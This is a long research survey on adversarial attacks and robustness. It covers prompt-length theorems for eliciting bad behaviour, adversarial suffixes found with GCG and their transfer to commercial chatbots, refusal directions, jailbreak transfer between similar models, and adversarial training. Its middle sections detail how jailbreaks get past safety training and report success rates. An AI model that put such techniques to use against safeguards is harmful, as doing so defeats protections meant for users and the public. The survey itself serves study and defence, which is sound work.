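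In the general theorem, β is a lower bound on how much each sentence adds, on average, to the logarithm of the odds. A behaviour score runs from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and a prompt exists that brings the model's expected score within ε of the bad component's level. Its length in sentences is

(1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

With α at one in a million, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 18 sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove that sampling n replies and returning the best-behaved one lengthens the required attack by only ln(n)/β sentences, or about seven for n = 1,000 and β = 1. A conversation can require a longer attack, because each refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for the good component.

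To estimate realistic values, they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it in place of the bad component. They estimated β at about 20 and found that prompts of roughly three sentences were enough to bring out the behaviour in the original model. In a version without safety training, β was about a fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier for a prompt to single out.

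The mixture formula by itself assumes very little, since any distribution can be split into parts. The strong assumptions are that one part behaves badly after every possible prompt and that the two parts remain easy to tell apart as the text gets longer. A non-zero probability of bad behaviour doesn't guarantee that either assumption holds. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and write a bad sentence one time in a million, independently each time. No prompt could make its bad behaviour more common.

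The good component may also predict attacks well. If safety training includes many attacks followed by refusals, an attack is no longer strong evidence that a bad answer will follow. If each sentence of the attack is 90% as probable under the good component as under the bad one, it multiplies the odds in favor of the bad component by only 1.11. Raising those odds from one in a million to even then takes about 131 sentences. If the two components predict the attack equally well, its length makes no difference.

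Wolf and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They couldn't extract the true components of a model, so the experiments used a retrained copy. Their guarantee covers only the next sentence, while a dangerous answer may need to be long and correct. They tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and a model may represent its willingness to give dangerous instructions differently from manner and opinion.

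The theorem is best read as a warning about models that infer from a prompt what kind of text they are continuing. In the example with β = 1, the prompt works because evidence accumulates across its sentences, and no single sentence has an outsized effect on the odds. These effects add up like the many small pixel effects in a linear classifier, except that a prompt has no perturbation budget.

### Harmless changes of format and wording

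Language models can also respond strongly to changes that nobody intended as an attack. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a label and its text. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 percentage points between two equivalent formats. Across 53 tasks, however, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats per task was only 7.5 points. The gap remained with larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt and after training to follow instructions.

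Some of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the other valid options. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared rigid methods like this with using a second language model to judge whether a written answer had the correct meaning. They tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which analysed 140,000 answers from four models, also found that differences in accuracy depended heavily on whether a program could extract an answer from the text.

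A model's average score can stay stable across prompts even when its results on individual questions change. It might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly with each of two prompts, but not the same 80. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of answers, and only 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 prompts. On the other 27%, the answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others.

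Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a similar pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, so a wording that helped on one question could hurt on another. When a model was trained on several wordings at once, they often produced opposing updates to the same weight. In models where training could change every weight, a method that resolved these conflicts nearly halved the variance per example with little loss of accuracy. At least part of this sensitivity therefore comes from training.

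The evidence on whether the problem shrinks as models improve is mixed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, though still sensitive. Increasing size alone does not always reduce sensitivity. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. Accuracy varied by 7.1 points in Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and by 2.6 points with 32 billion, but in Gemma 3 it varied more in the larger model (5.9 points) than in the smaller one (3.9 points). Accuracy also varied substantially in versions of GPT-5.2.

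Model size may also affect where in a prompt changes have the most effect. Within two model families, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* found that smaller models reacted more to changes in the second half of a prompt and larger models to changes in the first half.

Worst-case performance seems to improve less than average performance. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. According to the studies reviewed in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), larger models are comparatively robust, but even strong models can do much worse with some wordings, which are hard to predict. Better models and scoring have probably made ordinary format differences matter less, but some answers are still unstable.

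### Which failures are large responses to small changes?

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes prompt injections, jailbreaks and attacks on AI agents to a single cause, sensitivity to small variations in the input. One reason to group these attacks is that none of them changes the right response. A model should still refuse a disguised request and ignore a stranger's command. But the attacks change the input in different ways, and models fail for different reasons.

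| Failure | Change to the input | Likely reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Format sensitivity | A few characters, with the same meaning | The model reacts to irrelevant details |
| Jailbreak through competing objectives | Added text with a clear meaning | Other trained goals outweigh refusal |
| Jailbreak through mismatched generalisation | Most of the text, with the same underlying request | Safety training did not cover that form |
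| Prompt injection | An added command | The model does not reliably track who wrote it |

Only format sensitivity clearly fits Maloyan's description, and it is the closest of the four to the altered panda. But most of the studies compare formats an ordinary user might choose, so they don't show how much damage an attacker could do by searching for the worst format.

A prompt injection has a clear meaning even when it adds few tokens, such as a 15-token command that makes up 0.15% of a 10,000-token web page. Jailbreaks through competing objectives also depend on what the added text says. Wei and colleagues made them much less effective by changing the text's meaning while keeping its form. In both cases, the model responds to a meaningful change in much the way its training rewarded, but the developer wanted something else.

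Encoding a request changes much of its text, but the model still recovers the meaning. So making the model less sensitive to its input wouldn't teach it to refuse requests in a form that its safety training left out.

The rewording experiment by Ye and colleagues is harder to classify. Most of the attacks stopped working after rewording, even though the argument stayed the same, so the model was responding to style as well as meaning. The rewording changed much of the text, so it doesn't closely resemble a tiny perturbation, but the model still relied on style, which should have carried no authority. Prompt injection may therefore combine a missing boundary with a weakness similar to the one in image classifiers.

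## When do attacks transfer from one model to another?

A persuasive prompt may work on many chatbots because they have all learned the same language. It is more surprising when an attack tuned to one network's weights works on another network. The two networks must then have something in common, which could be their training data, the way they represent inputs internally, or their architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections that designers choose before training).

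### Transfer between image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples made for one image classifier often fooled others, including those with a different number of layers or trained on different images. How often examples transfer depends heavily on the attack. In Nakkiran's experiments, ordinary PGD examples fooled a newly trained network more than half the time, while examples he designed to exploit a single network almost never did.

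The most direct explanation is that the two networks have similar gradients. Suppose one model computes the score w·x and another computes v·x. Within an L2 budget of ε, the best attack on the first model is a step of length ε along w. That step moves the second model's score by

ε‖v‖·cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and v. The best attack on the second model would move its score by ε‖v‖, so the transferred attack has cos θ times the greatest possible effect. With a cosine of 0.3, the attacker needs a change 3.3 times as large to do the same damage. If w and v pointed in random directions, the cosine for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would typically be about 1/388, and the attack would be useless.

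Training on the same data can align two models' gradients. Suppose two linear classifiers, with weight vectors w and v, both give cats an average score of +1 and dogs an average score of −1, and let μ be the average cat picture minus the average dog picture. Then w·μ and v·μ both equal 2, however much the classifiers differ in other directions. Subtracting μ from a typical cat picture therefore takes both scores from +1 to −1. If the average cat and the average dog look nearly alike, μ is a small change, and an attacker can compute it without seeing either classifier. Vardi and colleagues' theorem on two-layer networks has a similar consequence, because the vector that fools the trained network depends only on the training examples.

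*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposed explanations for why attacks transfer between image models. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) identified conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between linear models and between quadratic ones. Demontis and colleagues (2019) argued that the similarity of the models' gradients and the complexity of the models also matter. Complexity could matter because an attack that relies on irregularities specific to one model's loss surface will fail on other models. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer because different networks learn similar non-robust features from the same data. These explanations are compatible, since networks that use the same features will tend to have similar gradients.

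### Suffixes that work on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes on two families of open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then tried the suffixes on commercial chatbots whose weights they couldn't access. They tested 388 harmful requests not used in the search. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
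|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus an instruction to open agreeably | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes found on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

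The suffixes transferred to most of these models, even though some of them split text into tokens differently. People usually quote the figures in the last row, which describe an attacker with four attempts per request. One long suffix, made by joining three others, worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, but no single suffix worked on more than 38.4% of requests to any of the other models. The suffixes almost never worked on Claude 2. The paper's summaries differ slightly from its table, giving 53.6% for GPT-4 in one place.

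Zou and colleagues suggest that transfer to the GPT models was strong because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Claude 1's success rate of 2.6% for suffixes found on Vicuna alone fits this idea. PaLM 2 may be an exception. Its rate was 31.7%, but for this model they checked eight replies per request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The rate for a single reply could be anywhere from about 5%, if the attack was equally likely to work on every request and the replies were independent, to 31.7%, if the eight replies to each request were always all harmful or all harmless. The comparison between PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence for or against the explanation.

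The search can also fit its source models too closely. When Zou and colleagues tracked one search on four models, the suffix's success on other models rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models stayed low. This is plausibly because the search first finds weaknesses the models share and later adds details that work only on the source models. Nakkiran's image attacks also suggest that a network has both shared weaknesses and weaknesses of its own.

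Some high success rates don't show that an attack transferred. The open model Pythia-12B answered nearly every request when Zou and colleagues added a suffix, but it did so about as often when they instead asked it to begin its reply agreeably. To measure a suffix's effect, researchers need to know how often the model gives harmful answers without it.

### When suffixes fail to transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search on the same groups of source models and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the attack success rate, counting any decrease as zero. A separate model, Llama Guard, judged whether each answer was harmful. Meade and colleagues say the earlier study instead checked answers for certain phrases, a method they consider brittle.

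Suffixes transferred especially badly to the six of the 13 models that had been through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. These six were two models each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. The average gain was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and on one Starling model. Because negative gains counted as zero, an average of zero means that no suffix raised the rate on those three models.

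Meade and colleagues tested each suffix on the same 25 requests they had used to find it, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the failure. With so few requests, a suffix that failed on all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%. But they ran three searches on each of three groups of source models, which gave nine suffixes. If all nine failed on every request, a rate that high is unlikely.

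Results for the other seven models were mixed. Suffixes from two of the three source groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes found on Vicuna alone worked on Guanaco-7B. Transfer sometimes failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, although that model had no preference training for safety.

Suffixes didn't transfer reliably between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 either, but many also failed on the model they were made for. Three suffixes that Meade and colleagues found on the larger version raised the attack success rate on that same version by only four percentage points on average. Testing a suffix that barely works on its source model reveals little about transfer, so this result partly reflects a weak search. The researchers stopped each search after 24 hours, and some searches on preference-trained models had found nothing useful by then.

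Zou and colleagues had far more success with the smaller Llama 2, where one suffix worked on 84% of new requests. The two studies used different judges and different selections of requests, which may explain some of the gap. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the earlier work, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but they saw little transfer to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had also been through preference training, so this training doesn't guarantee protection.

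Meade and colleagues later changed the paper's title, and even the first version made a narrower claim than "not universal" suggests. They claim that most runs of GCG fail to find a good suffix, and that suffixes from one group of source models don't work on most other models. They don't deny that some suffix could transfer to preference-trained models.

Models that had learned to be safe only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, and trained it on conversations that included answers from the safety-trained chat version. Across five sets of plainly worded harmful requests, the imitator gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the chat version. But GCG found effective suffixes for the imitator within a few steps, while the chat version was slower and harder to break.

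A suffix fitted to 25 requests on models of this kind often worked on other test sets too, including one about hate speech, a topic none of the 25 covered. A suffix can therefore reduce a model's general tendency to refuse.

### How a suffix affects refusal

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a language model's internal vectors has a strong effect on whether it refuses. To find this refusal direction, researchers record the vector h at the last token of many prompts, at one layer, and compute

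r = (average of h over harmful requests) − (average of h over harmless requests).

Adding r to the model's vectors makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

Suppose h has two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction r is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). A harmful request at (3, 2) has a dot product of 6 with r. A suffix that moves the request to (1.5, 4) halves the dot product to 3, and also moves the request by 2 in a direction unrelated to refusal.

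Ball and colleagues used these quantities to study why some suffixes work on requests they weren't made for. They used four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each model, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human graders 98.65% of the time in a separate check.

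Ball and colleagues found that whether a suffix made for one request worked on another depended little on how similar the requests were in meaning, for example whether both were about fraud. Similarity accounted for between 0% and 4.8% of the variation in success, depending on the model and on how they measured similarity. Including differences between individual requests and suffixes raised the explained share to between 61% and 79%. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

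The distance a suffix pushed the model's vector away from refusal predicted success much better. With the other measured quantities at their averages, increasing this distance by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by between 21 and 37 in the other models. In three of the four models, requests that started further along the refusal direction were significantly harder to attack. Movement in unrelated directions had smaller effects, positive in two models and negative in the other two.

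Ball and colleagues measured the push just before the model answered, with the suffix in place. A model that is about to comply will probably show less refusal in its vectors, whatever caused the change. Arditi and colleagues provide better evidence that the direction affects behaviour, because they changed it directly. Neither study explains why a string of odd tokens moves a model along this direction.

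Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. This may be because a suffix has to be stronger to work on a resistant model. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with suffixes found on the same model, so the asymmetry may mostly reflect how easy the target is to jailbreak. Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 was so rare that none of the three main predictors was statistically significant in that direction.

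### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a general rule for when jailbreaks transfer across 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each combination of jailbreak and request, about two million in all. The jailbreaks included readable prompts and encoded requests as well as suffixes.

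They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, they found every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, which are the other prompts whose internal vectors are closest to its own. The similarity is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in at least one. If 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Rotating or enlarging all of a model's vectors doesn't change the similarity, because each prompt keeps the same neighbours.

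For all 380 ordered pairs of models, Angell and colleagues then measured how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. No pair with high similarity had weak transfer by this measure. Pairs with low similarity varied widely, and some shared many jailbreaks. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Similar representations therefore seem to make transfer more likely, but models without them can still be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

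This correlation could have other causes, since models from the same family share training data and designs as well as representations. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. They trained a model from one family to imitate a model from another on harmless requests, while keeping its own refusals of harmful ones. In one of three pairs, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more likely to succeed on the model it had imitated.

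This is better evidence of a causal link, because the architectures stayed the same and the imitator never saw the other model's answers to harmful requests. But besides making the models more similar, imitation training may have changed which jailbreaks were strong on the imitator, leaving a set that would work better on any model. Comparing transfer to the imitated model with transfer to an unrelated one would help separate these explanations.

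Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in models' representations, not only gaps in safety training. But gaps in safety training would explain their results about as well. If two models represent an encoded request in the same way, and neither saw encoded requests during safety training, the same jailbreak will work on both.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal vectors

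Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's internal representations transfer poorly to another model unless the two models' internal directions line up. One might expect these attacks to transfer best if shared representations help attacks transfer.

The argument starts with two networks whose internal vectors are rotated copies of each other. The first computes a vector φ(x) and then the score w·φ(x), and the second computes the same score from the rotated vector. As in the calculation for overlapping features, the rotation does not affect an attack on the input.

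Adding the same change δ to the internal vector affects the two networks' scores differently. Suppose the first network has two internal dimensions and computes its score with weights w = (1, 0), so adding δ = (0.5, 0) raises the score by 0.5. If the second network's internal space is rotated by 90 degrees, its score depends only on the second dimension, and adding (0.5, 0) doesn't change it.

With H internal dimensions and a random rotation, the best L2 attack on the first network is as likely to lower the second network's score as to raise it, and its average effect is zero. The typical size of the effect is 1/√H of the effect on the first network, or about 1.6% for H = 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B. The chance that it reaches even 10% of the original effect is less than three in a billion.

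The calculation assumes that the two networks compute exactly the same function, so any attack on one network's input must also work on the other. Separately trained networks don't meet this assumption, as Nakkiran's examples show. The argument therefore explains how input attacks can transfer but doesn't imply that they will.

To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They searched for a single change that would make the networks classify images of one class as another, and applied it either to the pixels or to the vectors at one of four layers. Pixel changes worked nearly as well on new networks as on those used in the search. Changes to internal vectors mostly failed on new networks, though they worked on the source networks. At the earliest layer attacked, they sometimes partly transferred,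 perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest L∞ budget, 0.25, was about eight times the common 8/255, so the experiment is weak evidence about transfer under the usual limits.

They found the same pattern in language models. Instead of searching for tokens, they optimised a sequence of embedding vectors and placed it before each request. These vectors could jailbreak the model they were optimised for, although the results varied a lot from run to run. They had almost no effect on other models whose embedding vectors had the same length. This isn't surprising, because separately trained models have different embedding tables, so the same vector has a different meaning in each.

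Gupta and colleagues ran the more informative test on models whose internal directions did line up. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave 13 related models. Attacks on embeddings transferred consistently among these, often as successfully as on the source model. For any two of the 13, the average cosine between their vectors for the same text was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

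A second measure, CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among many texts and ignores rotations. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned models and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent ones. Some independent models therefore arrange texts in almost the same pattern but along different directions, like the rotated network in the calculation. This also reconciles the results with those of Angell and colleagues, whose similarity measure ignores rotations too. Two models can be similar enough by that measure to share text jailbreaks, while the directions of their vectors differ too much for an attack on embeddings to transfer.

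### Image attacks on models that also read text

The image attack by Carlini and colleagues targets vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. It threatens closed models only if it transfers. Gupta and colleagues report that two 2024 studies, by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues, found that such image jailbreaks transferred little or not at all between vision-language models. Schaeffer and colleagues found this even when they optimised one image against eight models at once.

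Text attacks on the same kind of model had different results. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to find suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tested them on 14 others, with no image in any of the inputs. A single suffix's success rate could range from 0% on one new model to 100% on another. Suffixes tended to transfer better to models built on the same language model as the sources, while the type of image network made little or no difference.

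These results seem to contradict the rule that attacks on inputs transfer, since pixels are an input. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image attack affects the language model in the way an internal attack does. A component called a projector converts the image network's output into vectors that the language model can process, and developers train a separate projector for each combination of image network and language model. When Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors just after this step, no two models had similar vectors for the same pictures. By the last layer, models built on the same language model did have similar vectors.

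They then skipped the image network and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer between models, which suggests that the projector prevents transfer from pixels. The test doesn't give an attacker a usable image, because there may be no image that produces those vectors.

The distinction between inputs and internal vectors is unclear for images, which could be classed as either. Gupta and colleagues classed them as internal after two studies had already found that image jailbreaks didn't transfer. Measured alignment is a better guide to whether an attack will transfer, because researchers can calculate it before testing the attack. So far, the evidence covers models that join a separate image network to a language model through a projector. Rando and colleagues also saw no transfer between models that process images and text together from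 the start, but Gupta and colleagues only suggest that the same explanation applies to those models.

### Does transfer show that the architecture is at fault?

Attacks transfer between models because training leads networks to similar functions. A shared design isn't enough to explain transfer, since it can make every network vulnerable without making them vulnerable to the same attacks. The theorems about random networks imply that each one has small changes that flip its output, but two networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, so an attack on one would do almost nothing to the other.

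Attack transfer can vary even when the architecture stays the same. In the artificial tasks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, between 5% and 98% of attacks transferred among networks with identical architectures, depending on which features occurred together in the data. Llama 2 7B and its imitator also share an architecture, but suffixes were far more effective on the imitator. Angell and colleagues increased transfer between models without changing the architecture of either.

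Attacks can also transfer between different architectures. Goodfellow and colleagues found that they transferred between a maxout network and a softmax classifier trained on the same images of digits.

Together, these results support shared data and shared representations as explanations of transfer. Architecture may still contribute, because a common design could make networks more likely to learn the same fragile patterns from similar data. The studies of language models can't separate the effects of architecture and data, because the open models they tested are all transformers and most were trained on overlapping collections of internet text. A direct test would be to train transformers and a different kind of language model on the same text, train more transformers on unrelated text, and compare how often attacks transfer across architectures and across datasets.

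## How much robustness has training bought, for images and for text?

If attacks work because networks learn fragile patterns from their data, developers should be able to reduce the problem by changing the training. The most direct way is adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. On a standard test with small photographs, this has raised accuracy under attack from zero to about 75%. Adversarial training also makes known attacks on language models much less successful, but it's harder than with images to tell how much weakness remains.

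### Training on the worst case

Madry and colleagues described adversarial training in 2017 as one optimisation problem inside another. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it in a form equivalent to

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

θ is the network's weights and y is the image's label. The inner part finds the most damaging change within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

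Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, which equal 1 and 0.05 when the label is +1, and −1 and −0.05 when it is −1. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the classifier's score multiplied by the label. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.1.

| Weights | Score without attack | Loss without attack | Score under the worst attack | Loss under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
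| 1.2 and 0 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.08 | 0.29 |

Ordinary training selects the first of these two options because its loss is lower without an attack, while adversarial training selects the second, which ignores the input that a change of 0.1 can reverse.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with PGD, usually with ten steps per image. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step then takes nine times as much compute. A rough count gives nearly the same figure. An ordinary training step computes the network's output, passes the error back through the layers and computes a gradient for the weights. If each of these takes one unit of compute, the step takes 3 units. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradient, so ten of them take 20. A common version of the method then trains on both the original and the attacked image, which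 takes another 6. The total is 26 units, nearly nine times as many as an ordinary step.

One-step attacks such as FGSM take much less compute, but networks trained on them can fail against many-step attacks. When this failure is sudden, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a fast method avoided it in only about half of runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided it, and a ResNet-18 reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10. The only method that did better in the paper's comparison used many-step attacks and took several times as much compute.

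### Robust accuracy since 2017

The best-known measure of progress is robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and an attack that doesn't use gradients. Using the same attacks on every network makes results much easier to compare and exposes defences that don't work. For example, four published defences on the late-2020 leaderboard scored below 2%. A network trained with the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scored 38.5%, so masked gradients probably don't explain its earlier results.

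The table combines the late-2020 leaderboard with later results from Bartoldson and colleagues and from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*.

| Year | Training method | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 59.5% |
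| 2020 | Leading method in late 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Better synthetic training images | 70.7% |
| 2023 | The same approach with a modified network design | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 74% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, added after adversarial training | 75.3% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 percentage points between the 2017 and 2020 results, but by only about 9 points between 2020 and 2024. Much of the improvement came from larger networks and more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use generative models to make millions more. The benefit of more data fits the theoretical result that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one.

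MeanSparse changes a network after training. It takes the average value of each channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places) over the training images, and replaces values close to that average with the average itself. If the average is 2 and the threshold is 0.1, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2, so an attack that moves a value from 2.02 to 2.08 has no effect. Amini and colleagues used this to raise a leading network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The gradient is zero wherever MeanSparse flattens the values, which can hinder attacks that rely on gradients, so an attack designed for this defence might undo part of the gain.

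Amini and colleagues claim that their network ranks first under RobustBench's rules, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The two networks differ by less than two points, so with either one, about a quarter of test images are still misclassified or vulnerable to attack.

Robust networks still make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same design. Robustness is lower on harder datasets. Amini and colleagues reported best results of 44.8% on CIFAR-100 with the same budget, and 62.1% on ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255.

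### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to their losses under attack. With perfect synthetic images, it is

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. By this formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, however much computation the developer uses.

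Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, about a billion times less. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, but it shows that larger versions of current methods are unlikely to reach that level. Using computation more efficiently helped somewhat, and they beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for running the network.

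They also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of all attacked images, because the attack changes the other 10% so much that the label no longer fits.

These images break the most important condition for an adversarial example, that the true label stays the same. If they are all among the 26% of images that the network got wrong, they account for about four in ten of its errors, and the gap between the network and people is about 16 points instead of 26. Attacks on ordinary networks probably confuse people less, because earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks made against robust networks fool people more easily.

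### A guarantee from random noise

Accuracy measured against known attacks is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance can alter the answer. Enforcing a Lipschitz bound can provide one, though tight bounds tend to reduce accuracy. Randomised smoothing provides one without restricting the network's weights.

Smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, and p is above one half, no change with an L2 norm smaller than

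R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in the bound for the two spheres.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary. If a share p of an image's noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and an attacker has to move it that far before half of the copies fall on the wrong side. For any other classifier with the same p, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

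With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. A computer can only estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is still only about 1.9.

More noise doesn't always give a larger radius, because it also makes the image harder to recognise. If p falls from 99% to 85% when σ doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.52.

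Certificates in the L2 norm are also weak against attacks that change every pixel a little. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each one by ε gives an L2 norm of about 55ε. A certified radius of 1.16 therefore covers L∞ changes of up to about 5.3/255. On a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, the same radius covers only about 0.8/255.

Smoothing can provide a guarantee because the share of noisy copies that get a given label changes gradually as the image changes. This is consistent with the finding by Goodfellow and colleagues that training on random noise does little to stop an attacker, because they tested a single answer from the network, which can change abruptly.

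### Why text is harder to certify

Random noise can't move a word slightly, but a program can hide words at random and take a vote. Suppose it makes many copies of a text, keeps each token in a copy with probability 10% and masks the rest. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a copy can get a different label only if it includes at least one of them, which happens with probability

1 − 0.9ʳ.

If 90% of copies originally get the winning label, the attacker has to change the label on at least 40% of copies to bring that share down to half. Replacing four tokens affects at most 34% of copies, which is too few, but replacing five can affect 41%. The certificate therefore covers up to four replaced tokens, and the classifier has to work with a tenth of the text.

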